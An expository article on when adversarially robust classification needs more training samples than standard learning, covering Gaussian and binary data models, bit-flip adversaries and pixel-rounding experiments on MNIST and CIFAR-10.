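# Data distributions on which adversarially robust learning needs few extra samples

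## What it means for robustness to cost extra samples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". In supervised learning, an algorithm builds the classifier from training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels, and the classifier is judged by how well it labels inputs outside the training set. Around 2013, researchers found that image classifiers with high accuracy on ordinary inputs could fail when those inputs were changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. The changed inputs are called adversarial examples, and adversarially robust learning tries to build classifiers that withstand them. This is difficult partly because, even where a robust classifier exists, an algorithm may need far more training examples to find it than to find a classifier that is accurate only on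 ordinary inputs. How many more depends on the probability distribution of the data.

### Two errors and two sample counts

Suppose that each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a vector of d numbers (d is the ambient dimension) and y is its label, and that all examples, in training and afterwards, come independently from one unknown distribution. The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a fresh pair. The robust error is the probability that a fresh x has at least one allowed perturbation x′ with f(x′) ≠ y. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) define both errors this way in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Leaving x unchanged counts as an allowed perturbation, so the robust error is never smaller than the standard error. Robust accuracy, which some papers call astuteness, is one minus the robust error.

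Which perturbations to allow is a modelling choice, and a common one is the sup-norm perturbation of size ε, which can change every coordinate of x at once, each by at most ε. The sup-norm of a vector is the size of its largest entry, so it depends only on the largest change in any single feature (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023, *It Is All About Data*). If pixels run from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.1 lets an adversary, the imagined opponent who picks the perturbation, brighten or darken each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has d = 3,072 coordinates, so a change that is slight in each of them can still be large in total, with a Euclidean length of up to ε√d.

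The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples needed to bring an error below a given target, say 1%. The robust sample-complexity gap is the ratio between the number needed for low robust error and the number needed for equally low standard error. A lower bound on the gap that holds for every possible algorithm is a much stronger claim than one that holds for a particular algorithm, because no better training method can get around it. The ratio is of interest only where some classifier has low robust error. If none does, no number of examples will help, and the gap is trivially infinite.

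### What the worst perturbation does to a linear classifier

For linear classifiers it is easy to write the effect of a sup-norm perturbation exactly, and much of the theory rests on the result. A linear classifier has a vector of weights w and returns the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. With labels +1 and −1, it labels x correctly when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. Call this number the score of the example. An adversary who adds δ to x changes the score by the sum of the terms y wᵢδᵢ. Since |δᵢ| ≤ ε, no term can be lower than −ε|wᵢ|. The adversary reaches that minimum in every coordinate at once by setting δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ), because the sup-norm limit applies to each coordinate separately and a large change in one leaves the allowance of the others untouched. The total loss is therefore

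ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁,

and the classifier is right on every allowed perturbation of x exactly when y⟨w, x⟩ > ε‖w‖₁. With weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for instance, the worst perturbation takes 0.35 off the score.

The size of the weight sum depends heavily on how the weights are spread. Among weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, the sum is 1 when a single coordinate carries all the weight and √d when all coordinates carry equal weight. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give an example of how this affects robust error. The two classes are Gaussians with unit noise in every coordinate, centred at μ and −μ. In one version every entry of μ equals 6/√d, and in the other the first entry is 6 and the rest are 0. Both versions of μ have length 6, so the best possible standard error is the same, and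 negligible. If an adversary can perturb each input by up to 6/√d in sup norm, it can move both centres to the origin in the version with many small entries, and the best robust error is one half. In the version with one large entry, the adversary can only reduce that entry from 6 to 6 − 6/√d, so for large d the best robust error remains negligible. Standard difficulty is therefore a poor guide to robust difficulty, even with unlimited training examples.

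### The two-Gaussian model

In the standard example of a real gap, a good robust classifier exists and the only difficulty is finding it. Schmidt and colleagues draw the label y as +1 or −1 with equal probability, then set x = yθ + σg. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its entries have typical size 1. The entries of g are independent standard normal numbers, and σ is the noise level. In their model, σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), so in high dimension the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal.

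One example is nonetheless enough for low standard error. A single pair (x, y) gives the weight vector w = yx. On a fresh point, the signal in the d coordinates adds up to a score of about d. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about σ²√d. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), the signal is several times this standard deviation, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that the standard error is at most 1% with high probability.

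Low robust error can take more examples than low standard error because the adversary's contributions do not cancel. Suppose the learner averages n examples, so that w is the mean of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. Each weight is then the true entry of θ plus an error of size about σ/√n. The average score is still about d, but while these errors are larger than the true entries, ‖w‖₁ is about dσ/√n up to a constant. The score exceeds ε‖w‖₁ only once √n passes roughly εσ, which means n of order ε²σ², or ε²√d when σ² is of order √d. The rigorous result is that if σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 and ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, then 64ε²√d examples bring the robust error of the averaging rule to 1% or less. For smaller ε, a single example is enough for both low standard error and low robust error. For a fixed ε within the range, the averaging rule needs more examples for low robust error than for low standard error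 by a factor of order √d.

No other rule does much better. Schmidt and colleagues show that if n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm, even a nonlinear one with unlimited computing power, has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, close to the 1/2 of random guessing.

The proof treats θ as random, with standard normal entries, and uses Bayes' rule to find what remains uncertain after n examples. Given these examples, a new positive point has a Gaussian distribution centred at m, and a new negative point has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance centred at −m, where m is the average of the yᵢxᵢ multiplied by n/(σ² + n). If no entry of m exceeds ε in size, the adversary can subtract m from every positive point and add it to every negative one, whatever the classifier. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at the origin, so any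 classifier errs half the time. When n is small, a typical entry of m is about √n/σ in size, and the largest of its d entries is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works until n reaches the order of ε²σ²/log d.

The logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds comes from counting only the cases in which the two classes coincide completely after the attack. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) also count the cases in which the shifted classes overlap heavily but only partly. This gives them the exact lowest robust error that any learner can reach after n examples, which closes the gap. They also prove that the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes with a known common shape is linear, so the need for extra samples does not come from needing a more complicated rule.

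The model is narrow, and the original analysis covers only part of it. Dan and colleagues point out that the analysis fixes the distance between the centres, caps ε at a quarter and deliberately keeps the noise low. They drop those restrictions and compare how fast the error approaches the best achievable level with and without an adversary. For unit noise and perturbations of limited Euclidean length, the robust rate is slower by at most a constant factor when ε is at most of order 1/‖μ‖, but it can be slower by a factor exponential in d when the centres are very far apart and the perturbations are very large. The exponential factor makes robust learning look harder than it is, since it partly reflects how easy the standard problem has become. Still, √d is clearly only one of many possible factors.

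The extra samples can also be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that in the same Gaussian model, one labelled example and sufficiently many unlabelled ones are enough for a robust classifier. Where labelling is the main expense in collecting data, the extra samples may therefore cost less than their number suggests.

### A worked example

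In this example, d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The figures below are calculated from the formulas above and do not appear in any of the papers. This σ is well above the range covered by the explicit constants in Schmidt and colleagues' upper bound, which require σ of about 0.3 or less at this dimension.

With one example, the weight vector is w = θ + 5g. Its squared length is about 10,000 × (1 + 25) = 260,000, so its length is about 510. The score of a fresh point has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 5 × 510 = 2,550. The mean is therefore about 3.9 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the standard classification error is roughly one in 20,000. But the absolute weights sum to about 40,700, so an adversary can cancel the mean score by changing each coordinate by 10,000/40,700, or about 0.25. This raises the robust error to about one half, although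 the change is twenty times smaller than the noise in each coordinate.

Averaging more examples leaves the average score where it was and shrinks the useless part of the weights:

| Examples averaged | Average score, in standard deviations | ε that cancels the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 14.1 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 17.9 | 0.99 |

At ε = 0.5, the classifier trained on one example fails on almost every point, while the classifier trained on 25 examples fails on about two points in a billion. The additional 24 examples barely improve standard error.

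These numbers are for the averaging rule alone, and a better learner might do better. The exact result of Bhagoji and colleagues covers every learner, but it assumes that the entries of θ are standard normal instead of ±1. With the same d and σ and with ε = 0.9, it gives a lowest possible robust error of about 0.48 after two examples and about 0.04 after ten. The error falls below one in 20,000, the level that standard error reaches after one example, only after about 25 examples. The gap here is therefore about 25-fold, and its match with σ² = 25 is not a coincidence.

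### From the model to data

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues also looked for the gap in real images. They used adversarial training, which minimises the training loss at the worst allowed perturbation of each example. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the training set fully even against the adversary, but on the test set its robust accuracy was 47% and its standard accuracy about 87%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Both results are consistent with robustness needing more data, but they do not establish it, because testing one training method is not enough to tell a shortage of examples from a weakness of the method.

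The lower bound also doesn't automatically apply to images. It assumes noise of order d^(1/4) and a learner with no prior knowledge of θ, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may be less noisy, or that a learner may have useful prior information about them. They also give a data model with two-valued coordinates in which a learner that rounds its inputs needs no extra samples. Xiong and colleagues, who reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness, list the data distribution among the factors that determine how many samples a robust model needs. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This doesn't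 settle the matter for images, because the gap occurs on particular distributions, and the question is which structure in the data removes it.

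## Binary data: thresholding removes the gap

The simplest structure that removes the gap is a limit on the values a coordinate can take. Alongside the two-Gaussian model, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. They had in mind MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images whose pixels are mostly close to pure black or pure white. Without an adversary, the two models are about equally easy to learn, and one example can be enough for either. Against a sup-norm adversary, the Gaussian model needs more examples than the Bernoulli model by a factor of order √d.

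### One example for low standard error

In the Bernoulli model, an unknown vector θ with entries ±1 represents the positive class and −θ the negative class. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, each coordinate xᵢ independently equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. The class bias τ is small, so one coordinate carries little information about the label, but thousands together nearly determine it.

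A learner with a single example (x, y) can use the weights w = yx, as in the Gaussian model. Each weight has the correct sign with probability 1/2 + τ. On a fresh example, each coordinate adds +1 or −1 to the score, with an average of (2τ)² = 4τ². The score therefore has a mean of 4τ²d and a standard deviation of about √d. The ratio of the two, 4τ²√d, does not shrink as d grows if τ shrinks no faster than d^(−1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove that the standard error is at most exp(−2τ⁴d), with probability at least 1 − exp(−τ²d/2) over the draw of the training example. This bound is 1% or less once τ reaches about 1.23·d^(−1/4).

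### What the adversary does to linear classifiers

A sup-norm adversary can lower a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁. In this model, each coordinate agrees with its class only slightly more often than not, so it adds at most 2τ|wᵢ| to the average score. The average score is therefore at most 2τ‖w‖₁ for any weights, including the ideal w = θ. When ε exceeds 2τ, the adversary can lower the score by more than its average.

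For ε above 3τ, Schmidt and colleagues show that every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however many examples the learner has. The proof treats each coordinate as copying its class with probability 2τ and otherwise being a fair coin flip, so that it agrees with the class with probability 1/2 + τ. The copying part adds at most 2τ‖w‖₁ to the score on average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds one and a half times its mean at most two-thirds of the time, so this part stays below 3τ‖w‖₁ at least a third of the time. The coin flips are as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so their contribution is zero or negative at least half the time. Both events occur together with probability at least 1/6, and the adversary can then cause an error. The robust error can be much higher than 1/6. For w = θ and ε = 3τ, it is at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²d/2), which is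 nearly 1 in high dimension.

When ε is below 3τ, a good linear classifier can exist, but finding it takes many examples. With τ of order d^(−1/4), Schmidt and colleagues prove that any rule that outputs a linear classifier has an expected robust error close to one half unless n is at least of order ε²d/log d. The Gaussian bound is smaller for the same ε, at ε²√d/log d. But ε is at most of order d^(−1/4) here, so the binary bound is at most about √d/log d examples, much as in the Gaussian model with constant ε.

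The proof bounds how much n examples reveal about θ. Each example raises or lowers the log-odds that θᵢ is +1 rather than −1 by about 4τ. Most of these shifts cancel, so after n examples the total is of order τ√n, up to a logarithmic factor needed to bound all d coordinates at once. The expected score of any weight vector w the learner picks is then at most of order τ²√n·‖w‖₁, and it must exceed ε‖w‖₁. So n must be at least of order ε²/τ⁴, where 1/τ⁴ is of order d.

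Adversarial training does not get around the limit at 2τ. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) studied linear classifiers with bounded weights on the Bernoulli model, with the negative of the score as the loss. They compared the loss of adversarially and ordinarily trained classifiers on unperturbed test data. If ε is above 2τ, the difference tends to grow with the number of training examples and never closes. If ε is below 2τ, it first grows and later shrinks to zero. (Their τ is twice the one used here.) This happens because the solution to the adversarial training problem gives zero weight to every coordinate that agrees with the label by less than ε on average in the sample. The true average is 2τ, so when ε is above 2τ, more data leads the training to discard more coordinates, until none remain. The loss is only a rough stand-in for classification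 error, since it keeps falling as scores grow, but the training does discard useful coordinates.

### Rounding undoes the perturbation exactly

Thresholding makes those discarded coordinates usable. Let T be the operation that replaces each coordinate by +1 if it is zero or more and by −1 otherwise. If ε < 1, an adversary can lower a +1 only as far as 1 − ε, which is still positive, and raise a −1 only as far as −1 + ε, which is still negative. T therefore maps every perturbed input back to the original x. A classifier that applies T and then the one-example weights gives the same answer on all allowed perturbations as on x, so its robust error equals its standard error. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that one example gives a robust error of at most 1% for every ε < 1, under the same condition on τ as before.

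This argument does not depend on the probabilities in the Bernoulli model. For any distribution on vectors of ±1 and any classifier, thresholding the input first makes the robust error equal to the standard error, so the sample-complexity gap is exactly 1. No method can withstand ε ≥ 1, because the adversary can then move every input to the origin, where a classifier has to give both classes the same label and therefore misclassifies half of the examples.

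The argument depends on the coordinates lying near +1 or −1. If each coordinate is within η of one of these values, thresholding still recovers the nearer value when ε is below 1 − η. The tolerable ε shrinks to zero as coordinates spread towards zero, and experiments are needed to determine how well real images fit the pattern.

### A worked example

The example below uses d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1. Its figures are calculated from the definitions and do not appear in Schmidt and colleagues' paper.

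The one-example classifier's score has a mean of 4 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 400 and a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier gets about 3 in 100,000 unperturbed examples wrong. (The general bound exp(−2τ⁴d) is looser, at 14%.) Every weight is +1 or −1, so a perturbation of ε = 0.04 can lower the score by 0.04 × 10,000 = 400, which equals the mean. About half of all examples are then misclassified. At ε = 0.08 nearly all of them are, although each coordinate moves by only 4% of the distance between its two possible values.

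Averaging more examples raises the ε that cancels the linear classifier's mean score, but never above 2τ = 0.2. This ε is about 0.10 with four examples and about 0.17 with 25. With thresholding, the classifier learned from a single example has the same error, 3 in 100,000, at ε = 0.04, 0.2 and 0.99.

At d = 10,000, the direct calculation is a better guide than the lower bound for linear classifiers. The explicit version of the bound has a factor of 5,000 in the denominator, and for these values of d and τ it doesn't even rule out a single example being enough. The bound does show how the number of examples needed grows with dimension.

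### Where the gap comes from

The Gaussian lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including any that rounds its inputs, but the Bernoulli lower bound covers only linear classifiers, and thresholding the inputs first removes the gap. The gap is therefore a property of the data in the Gaussian model but depends on the choice of classifier in the Bernoulli model. An experimenter who trained only linear classifiers would see similar gaps on both kinds of data and could not detect this difference.

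Thresholding keeps the adversary from exploiting the learner's errors about θ, but it does not correct them. After one example in the worked case above, about 4,000 of the 10,000 weights have the wrong sign, and they are still wrong after the learner adds thresholding. In the Gaussian model, the adversary can shift the two classes until they have the same distribution, so a shifted input gives no information about its original class. This is impossible on binary data when ε is below 1. Two different vectors of ±1 differ by 2 in at least one coordinate, so no point lies within ε of both, and the learner can always recover the original from a perturbed input.

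### When the adversary can flip bits

If an adversary flips a +1 to a −1, the result is still a binary vector, so thresholding leaves it unchanged. The natural limit on such an adversary is a budget ρ, the maximum number of coordinates it may flip.

Against this adversary, the Bernoulli model does have a gap that comes from the data. The following calculation extends the worked example and adapts the Gaussian argument. Let ρ be 500, or 5% of the bits, and let θ be uniformly random. After one training example, a fresh positive input agrees with the weights in each coordinate with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and a fresh negative input with probability 0.48. The adversary can flip agreeing bits of positive inputs at random until the probability of agreement is exactly one half, and do the same to the disagreeing bits of negative inputs. This takes about 200 flips, with a standard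 deviation of 14, which is well within the budget of 500. Both classes then consist of fair coin flips, so every classifier errs half the time.

Standard learning needs one example here, while robust learning needs more than one but no more than 25. With 25 examples, a learner that gives each coordinate the sign most of them support gets about 85% of the signs right, and the mean score is about 1,385. Each flip lowers the score by at most 2, so the adversary can lower it by at most 1,000. That leaves a mean of at least 385, which is nearly four standard deviations above zero.

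### Bit flips and Boolean functions

A separate line of work studies how the required number of examples grows with ρ when the label is a fixed function of the bits. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, count a problem as efficiently learnable if the number of examples is at most a polynomial in d. They also define robust error differently. If c is the true labelling function and h the learned one, the definition used so far compares h(x′) with c(x), the label of the original input, while theirs compares h(x′) with c(x′), the true label of the perturbed input. They call their version "exact in the ball" and the usual one "constant in the ball".

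The two definitions of robust error can disagree completely. A parity function returns whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, so flipping any of those bits changes the correct answer. Under the usual definition, even the true function has a robust error of 1 at a budget of one flip. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the true function has zero robust error at any budget, and so does a learner that finds it exactly. However, measuring this error requires knowing the true labels of inputs outside the data.

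Without assumptions about the distribution, a single bit flip can make learning impossible under the exact-in-the-ball definition. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every input are equal and the label is either the first bit or the second. The two rules agree on every example, so no amount of data can distinguish them. After one flip the two bits differ, and any hypothesis disagrees with at least one of the rules, so its robust error is at least one half for one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to every nontrivial class of functions, using distributions that give every input some probability. Worst-case guarantees that hold for all distributions do not contradict this. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved an early guarantee of that kind under the usual definition, and their technique does not carry over to the exact-in-the-ball one,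 as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*.

Positive results need a distribution without sharp jumps. A distribution on binary vectors is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit changes the probability of an input by a factor of at most α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. The inputs of the Bernoulli model with τ = 0.1 have α = 1.5, but the theorems don't cover this model because its labels are noisy. A monotone conjunction is a function that is true when all the bits in some chosen set are 1. Gourdeau and colleagues show in the 2019 paper that polynomially many examples are enough to learn monotone conjunctions under log-Lipschitz distributions if ρ is at most of order log d. No polynomial number is enough under the uniform distribution once ρ grows faster than log d.

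#### Why the limit is log d

The lower bound uses two conjunctions of 2ρ bits each that share no bits. Under the uniform distribution, a random input satisfies a given one with probability 2^(−2ρ). For ρ = 10 that is about one in a million, so a learner with 10,000 examples will almost certainly see only the label "false" and cannot tell which conjunction is the true one. But about half of all inputs already have at least 10 of the second conjunction's 20 bits set to 1, so an adversary can complete it with at most 10 flips, without touching the bits of the first. The two conjunctions then disagree, and any hypothesis is wrong about one of them. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues made the dependence on the adversary's budget ρ explicit by showing that, for any κ below 2 and large enough d, robust learning needs at least 2^(κρ) examples. Standard learning of conjunctions takes a number of examples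 proportional to d, and the robust requirement overtakes it in order of growth once ρ exceeds log₂√d, or about 7 flips for d = 10,000.

This lower bound depends on the definition of robust error. Under the usual definition, a flipped input keeps its original label. A hypothesis that always answers "false" is then almost perfectly robust without any training data, because it is wrong on only one original input in a million and no flips can change its answer. The exponentially many samples are needed to learn the true function on inputs that the distribution almost never produces. This matters only if a flipped input should take the label that the true function gives it.

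The upper bound holds because the learner can handle both short and long conjunctions. It starts with all d bits and deletes any bit that is 0 in an example labelled "true". If the true conjunction has only about log d bits, the learner sees enough such examples to find it exactly. If it is much longer than ρ, the adversary can rarely make it true. For example, if the conjunction has 40 bits and the adversary can flip 10, an input from the uniform distribution typically has about 20 zeros among those 40 bits, and only about one input in a thousand has 10 or fewer. The learner never deletes a bit that belongs to the true conjunction, so its hypothesis is false whenever the true conjunction is. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses these long conjunctions as an example of robust learning without exact learning.

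The 2022 paper extends the result for log d flips to k-decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules that each test at most k bits. The inputs on which the learned list and the true list differ form a union of sets that simple formulas describe. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if such a set is rare enough, the inputs within log d flips of it are rare too. An ordinary learning algorithm is therefore robust if it runs with a stricter accuracy target. The number of examples needed is polynomial in d, but the exponent is of order k·8^k·(1 + α)^(2k²). Under the uniform distribution, that expression equals 32 for k = 1 and 32,768 for k = 2, so the result mainly shows what is possible in principle. Gourdeau and colleagues left open whether every efficient standard learner is also robust to log d flips under the uniform distribution, and named linear threshold functions as the natural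 next case.

Letting the learner ask for labels helps only if it can ask about inputs far enough from its training examples. A learner that can ask for the label of any input can identify a monotone conjunction by starting from the all-ones vector and setting one bit to 0 at a time. But *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) shows that if the learner can ask only about inputs near its training examples, conjunctions still take at least 2^ρ examples under the uniform distribution, so the limit on ρ stays at log d.

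Redundancy in the data can protect against bit flips, much as thresholding protects against small perturbations. In a construction from the 2019 paper, each original bit appears 2k + 1 times in the input, so a majority vote within each block undoes any k flips. The number of examples needed for robust learning does not depend on k. The construction also adds one bit that holds the label. A standard learner can read this bit, but a robust learner has to solve the original problem because the adversary may flip the label bit. If the original problem is computationally hard, robust learning is hard too, because of the computing time it needs rather than the number of examples.

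## Thresholding and pixel rounding on real images

The thresholding argument for binary data applies to images only to the extent that their pixel values are near the ends of the range. Most of the relevant experiments were run between 2017 and 2019 and are now dated, because the networks were small and some of the attacks were weak. They are still useful for testing the theory, because the test depends on the contrast between datasets, and the datasets have not changed.

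### How many pixels are nearly black or white

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, took a measurement from which the share of near-binary pixels can be estimated. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the adversary must produce a valid image, a pixel in the middle of the range can move within an interval of length 2ε, while a pixel at exactly 0 or 1 can move within an interval of length ε. Ding and colleagues multiplied these lengths over all pixels of an image and averaged the base-2 logarithm of the product over the test set. Each pixel at 0 or 1 lowers the logarithm by one, and each other pixel within ε of 0 or 1 lowers it by less than one.

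For MNIST at ε = 0.3, the average falls 720 short of its maximum, out of a possible 784. This means at least 720 of the 784 pixels in an average image (92%) lie within 0.3 of pure black or pure white. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the shortfall is only 84 out of a possible 3,072. Because the two values of ε are very different, a useful baseline for each dataset is an imaginary dataset whose pixel values are spread evenly over the range. A short calculation that is not in the paper gives a baseline shortfall of about 208 at MNIST's size and ε, and about 85 at CIFAR-10's. By this measure, MNIST is far more binary than evenly spread pixels, while CIFAR-10 is no more binary than they are.

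### A thresholding layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 by training networks on random subsets of MNIST. Each subset had equal numbers of images from each class, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They attacked every trained network with perturbations of several sizes. For each subset size and test perturbation, they kept the best accuracy over all training settings, so that the curves would reflect the dataset more than any single network.

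They then repeated the experiment with the network's first layer replaced by a fixed one that turns each pixel x into two numbers, max(x − ε, 0) and max(x − (1 − ε), 0). The difference between these numbers is nearly a rounded pixel. It equals 0 for every x below ε and 1 − 2ε for every x above 1 − ε, and rises linearly in between. With ε = 0.1, a black pixel that the adversary brightens to 0.1 still gives 0, and a white pixel darkened to 0.9 still gives 0.8. Later layers can compute this difference, and so can undo the perturbation of any pixel that began as pure black or white.

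With this layer, the networks reached good robust accuracy on MNIST from "significantly fewer samples". Schmidt and colleagues plot the gain as curves but don't give a number for it, so the experiment supports the direction of the theory's prediction but doesn't test its size. At ε = 0.1, the layer alone brought ordinarily trained networks close to the best robustness then known. Extra capacity cannot explain this, because the original network could have learned the same two filters, and fixing them only restricts what the network can learn. The more likely explanation is that the network no longer has to learn the thresholds from data.

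On CIFAR-10, thresholding filters made no significant difference. This is expected if few of the dataset's pixels are near the ends of the range, but a test on one architecture cannot rule out that a better-designed layer would help.

Networks can also learn to threshold images during adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported 89% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 after adversarial training. The first layer of a robust network used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each had a single non-zero weight, so it passed on a rescaled copy of the image, cut off at a threshold. Mądry and colleagues also tried to build such filters in by hand, but failed. The fixed layer that Schmidt and colleagues used a year later worked better, although its striking result for networks without adversarial training was at ε = 0.1.

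Robustness measured on MNIST may be overstated. A filter with a learned threshold has constant output below that threshold, so its gradient there is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient may miss adversarial examples that exist. This is called gradient masking. Researchers suspected that learned thresholds caused it, but *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of such filters in a network and the presence of masking. Sup-norm robustness also covers only one kind of perturbation. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) described the dataset as "far from being solved", because every network at the time could still be fooled by changes that were small or made no sense to a human.

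### Attacks that supply the missing gradient

Gradient masking is a much greater problem for defences that round the input outright. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has no gradient to follow. A network with rounded inputs can therefore look robust only because the attack has stalled.

Thermometer encoding, a well-known case, replaces each pixel value with a string of bits that records which of several levels the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to break the nearly linear response of networks to their inputs, and on CIFAR-10 it appeared on its own to give 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

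*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) evaluated thermometer encoding with an attack called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack uses the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaces it with a smooth function to compute the gradient. The encoding alone gave limited protection against this attack. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, which reached 50% accuracy at the same ε, so the encoding added no robustness beyond what the training provided.

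### Codewords must be far apart and still describe the image

That left open whether better rounding levels could succeed, since thermometer encoding uses the same levels for every dataset. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied the general method, in which the classifier replaces each pixel with the nearest entry in a list of codewords. They named two conditions for it to work. The codewords must be far enough apart that a perturbation cannot change which one is nearest (separability), and the rounded images must keep enough information for some classifier to label them accurately (representativity).

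The method provably works in an idealised model where pixels form tight clusters. The true codewords are at least Γ apart, and every pixel lies within Γ/8 of one of them. A simple algorithm estimates the codewords by taking the most common pixel value, deleting all values near it, and repeating. With enough pixels, each estimate is within some small distance ν of the truth. If an adversary then moves each pixel by up to 5ν, the perturbed pixel is at most Γ/8 + 6ν from the estimate of its own codeword and at least 7Γ/8 − 6ν from any other estimate. The first distance is smaller whenever Γ > 16ν, so rounding always picks the right codeword. The network that receives the rounded image therefore only has to tolerate errors of ν in the codewords for the whole classifier to withstand perturbations of 5ν. Estimating the codewords requires no labels, and every image contributes hundreds of pixels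 to the estimate.

Chen and colleagues then tested rounding against the approximate-gradient attack on five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in many categories). The table gives results for adversarially trained networks that had no further training on rounded images. Each cell shows standard accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent.

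| Dataset | ε | No rounding | 2 values per channel | 16 values per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 / 92.7 | 98.2 / 97.3 | not reported |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.3 / 71.5 | 82.7 / 66.5 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.3 / 45.5 | 74.6 / 34.3 | 87.1 / 47.1 |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 94.1 / 74.3 | 68.4 / 55.6 | 93.9 / 75.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 96.4 / 5.2 | 56.2 / 11.9 | 96.1 / 11.8 |

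MNIST is the only dataset here on which rounding pixels to two values improves robust accuracy with almost no loss of standard accuracy. The contrast is stronger for networks trained without adversarial examples. On MNIST, rounding raised such a network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75%. On CIFAR-10, at the much smaller ε of 2/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 18% but cut standard accuracy from 95% to 38%. Retraining on rounded images raised accuracy under attack to 46% and standard accuracy to 80%, which was still 15 points lower than before rounding.

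Choosing the codewords from the data helped little on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 300 fitted codewords raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 45.5% to 46.9%. On ImageNet, 500 codewords raised accuracy under attack from 5.2% to a still low 16.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, however, rounding to two codewords chosen by a clustering method and then retraining gave 74.3% accuracy under attack and 87.6% standard accuracy, both higher than without rounding.

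#### Why colour photographs fail the test

The histogram of MNIST pixel values has a high peak at black, another near white, and very little in between, so two codewords can be both far apart and accurate. CIFAR-10's training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues saw no clearly separate groups when they plotted a sample of these in a cube with axes for red, green and blue. The colours are densest along the cube's grey diagonal, where the algorithm picks its codewords. Those codewords are close together and represent vivid colours inaccurately.

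The two conditions conflict. With 16 evenly spaced levels per channel, neighbouring levels are 17 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255, so an adversary that can move each value by up to 8 steps can push any value across a rounding boundary unless it sits exactly on a level. With two levels there is one boundary, and only 16 of the 256 possible values lie within reach of it, but the rounded picture loses most of its shading. If the values were evenly spread, the adversary could still flip about 190 of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, so rounding would in effect turn a sup-norm adversary into one that flips bits.

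Chen and colleagues made a similar count on the images themselves. In the median MNIST image, the adversary can change the codeword of about 47 of the 784 pixels. With 300 codewords, they estimate that the adversary can produce 300^276 different rounded versions of the median CIFAR-10 image, compared with 2^47 for MNIST.

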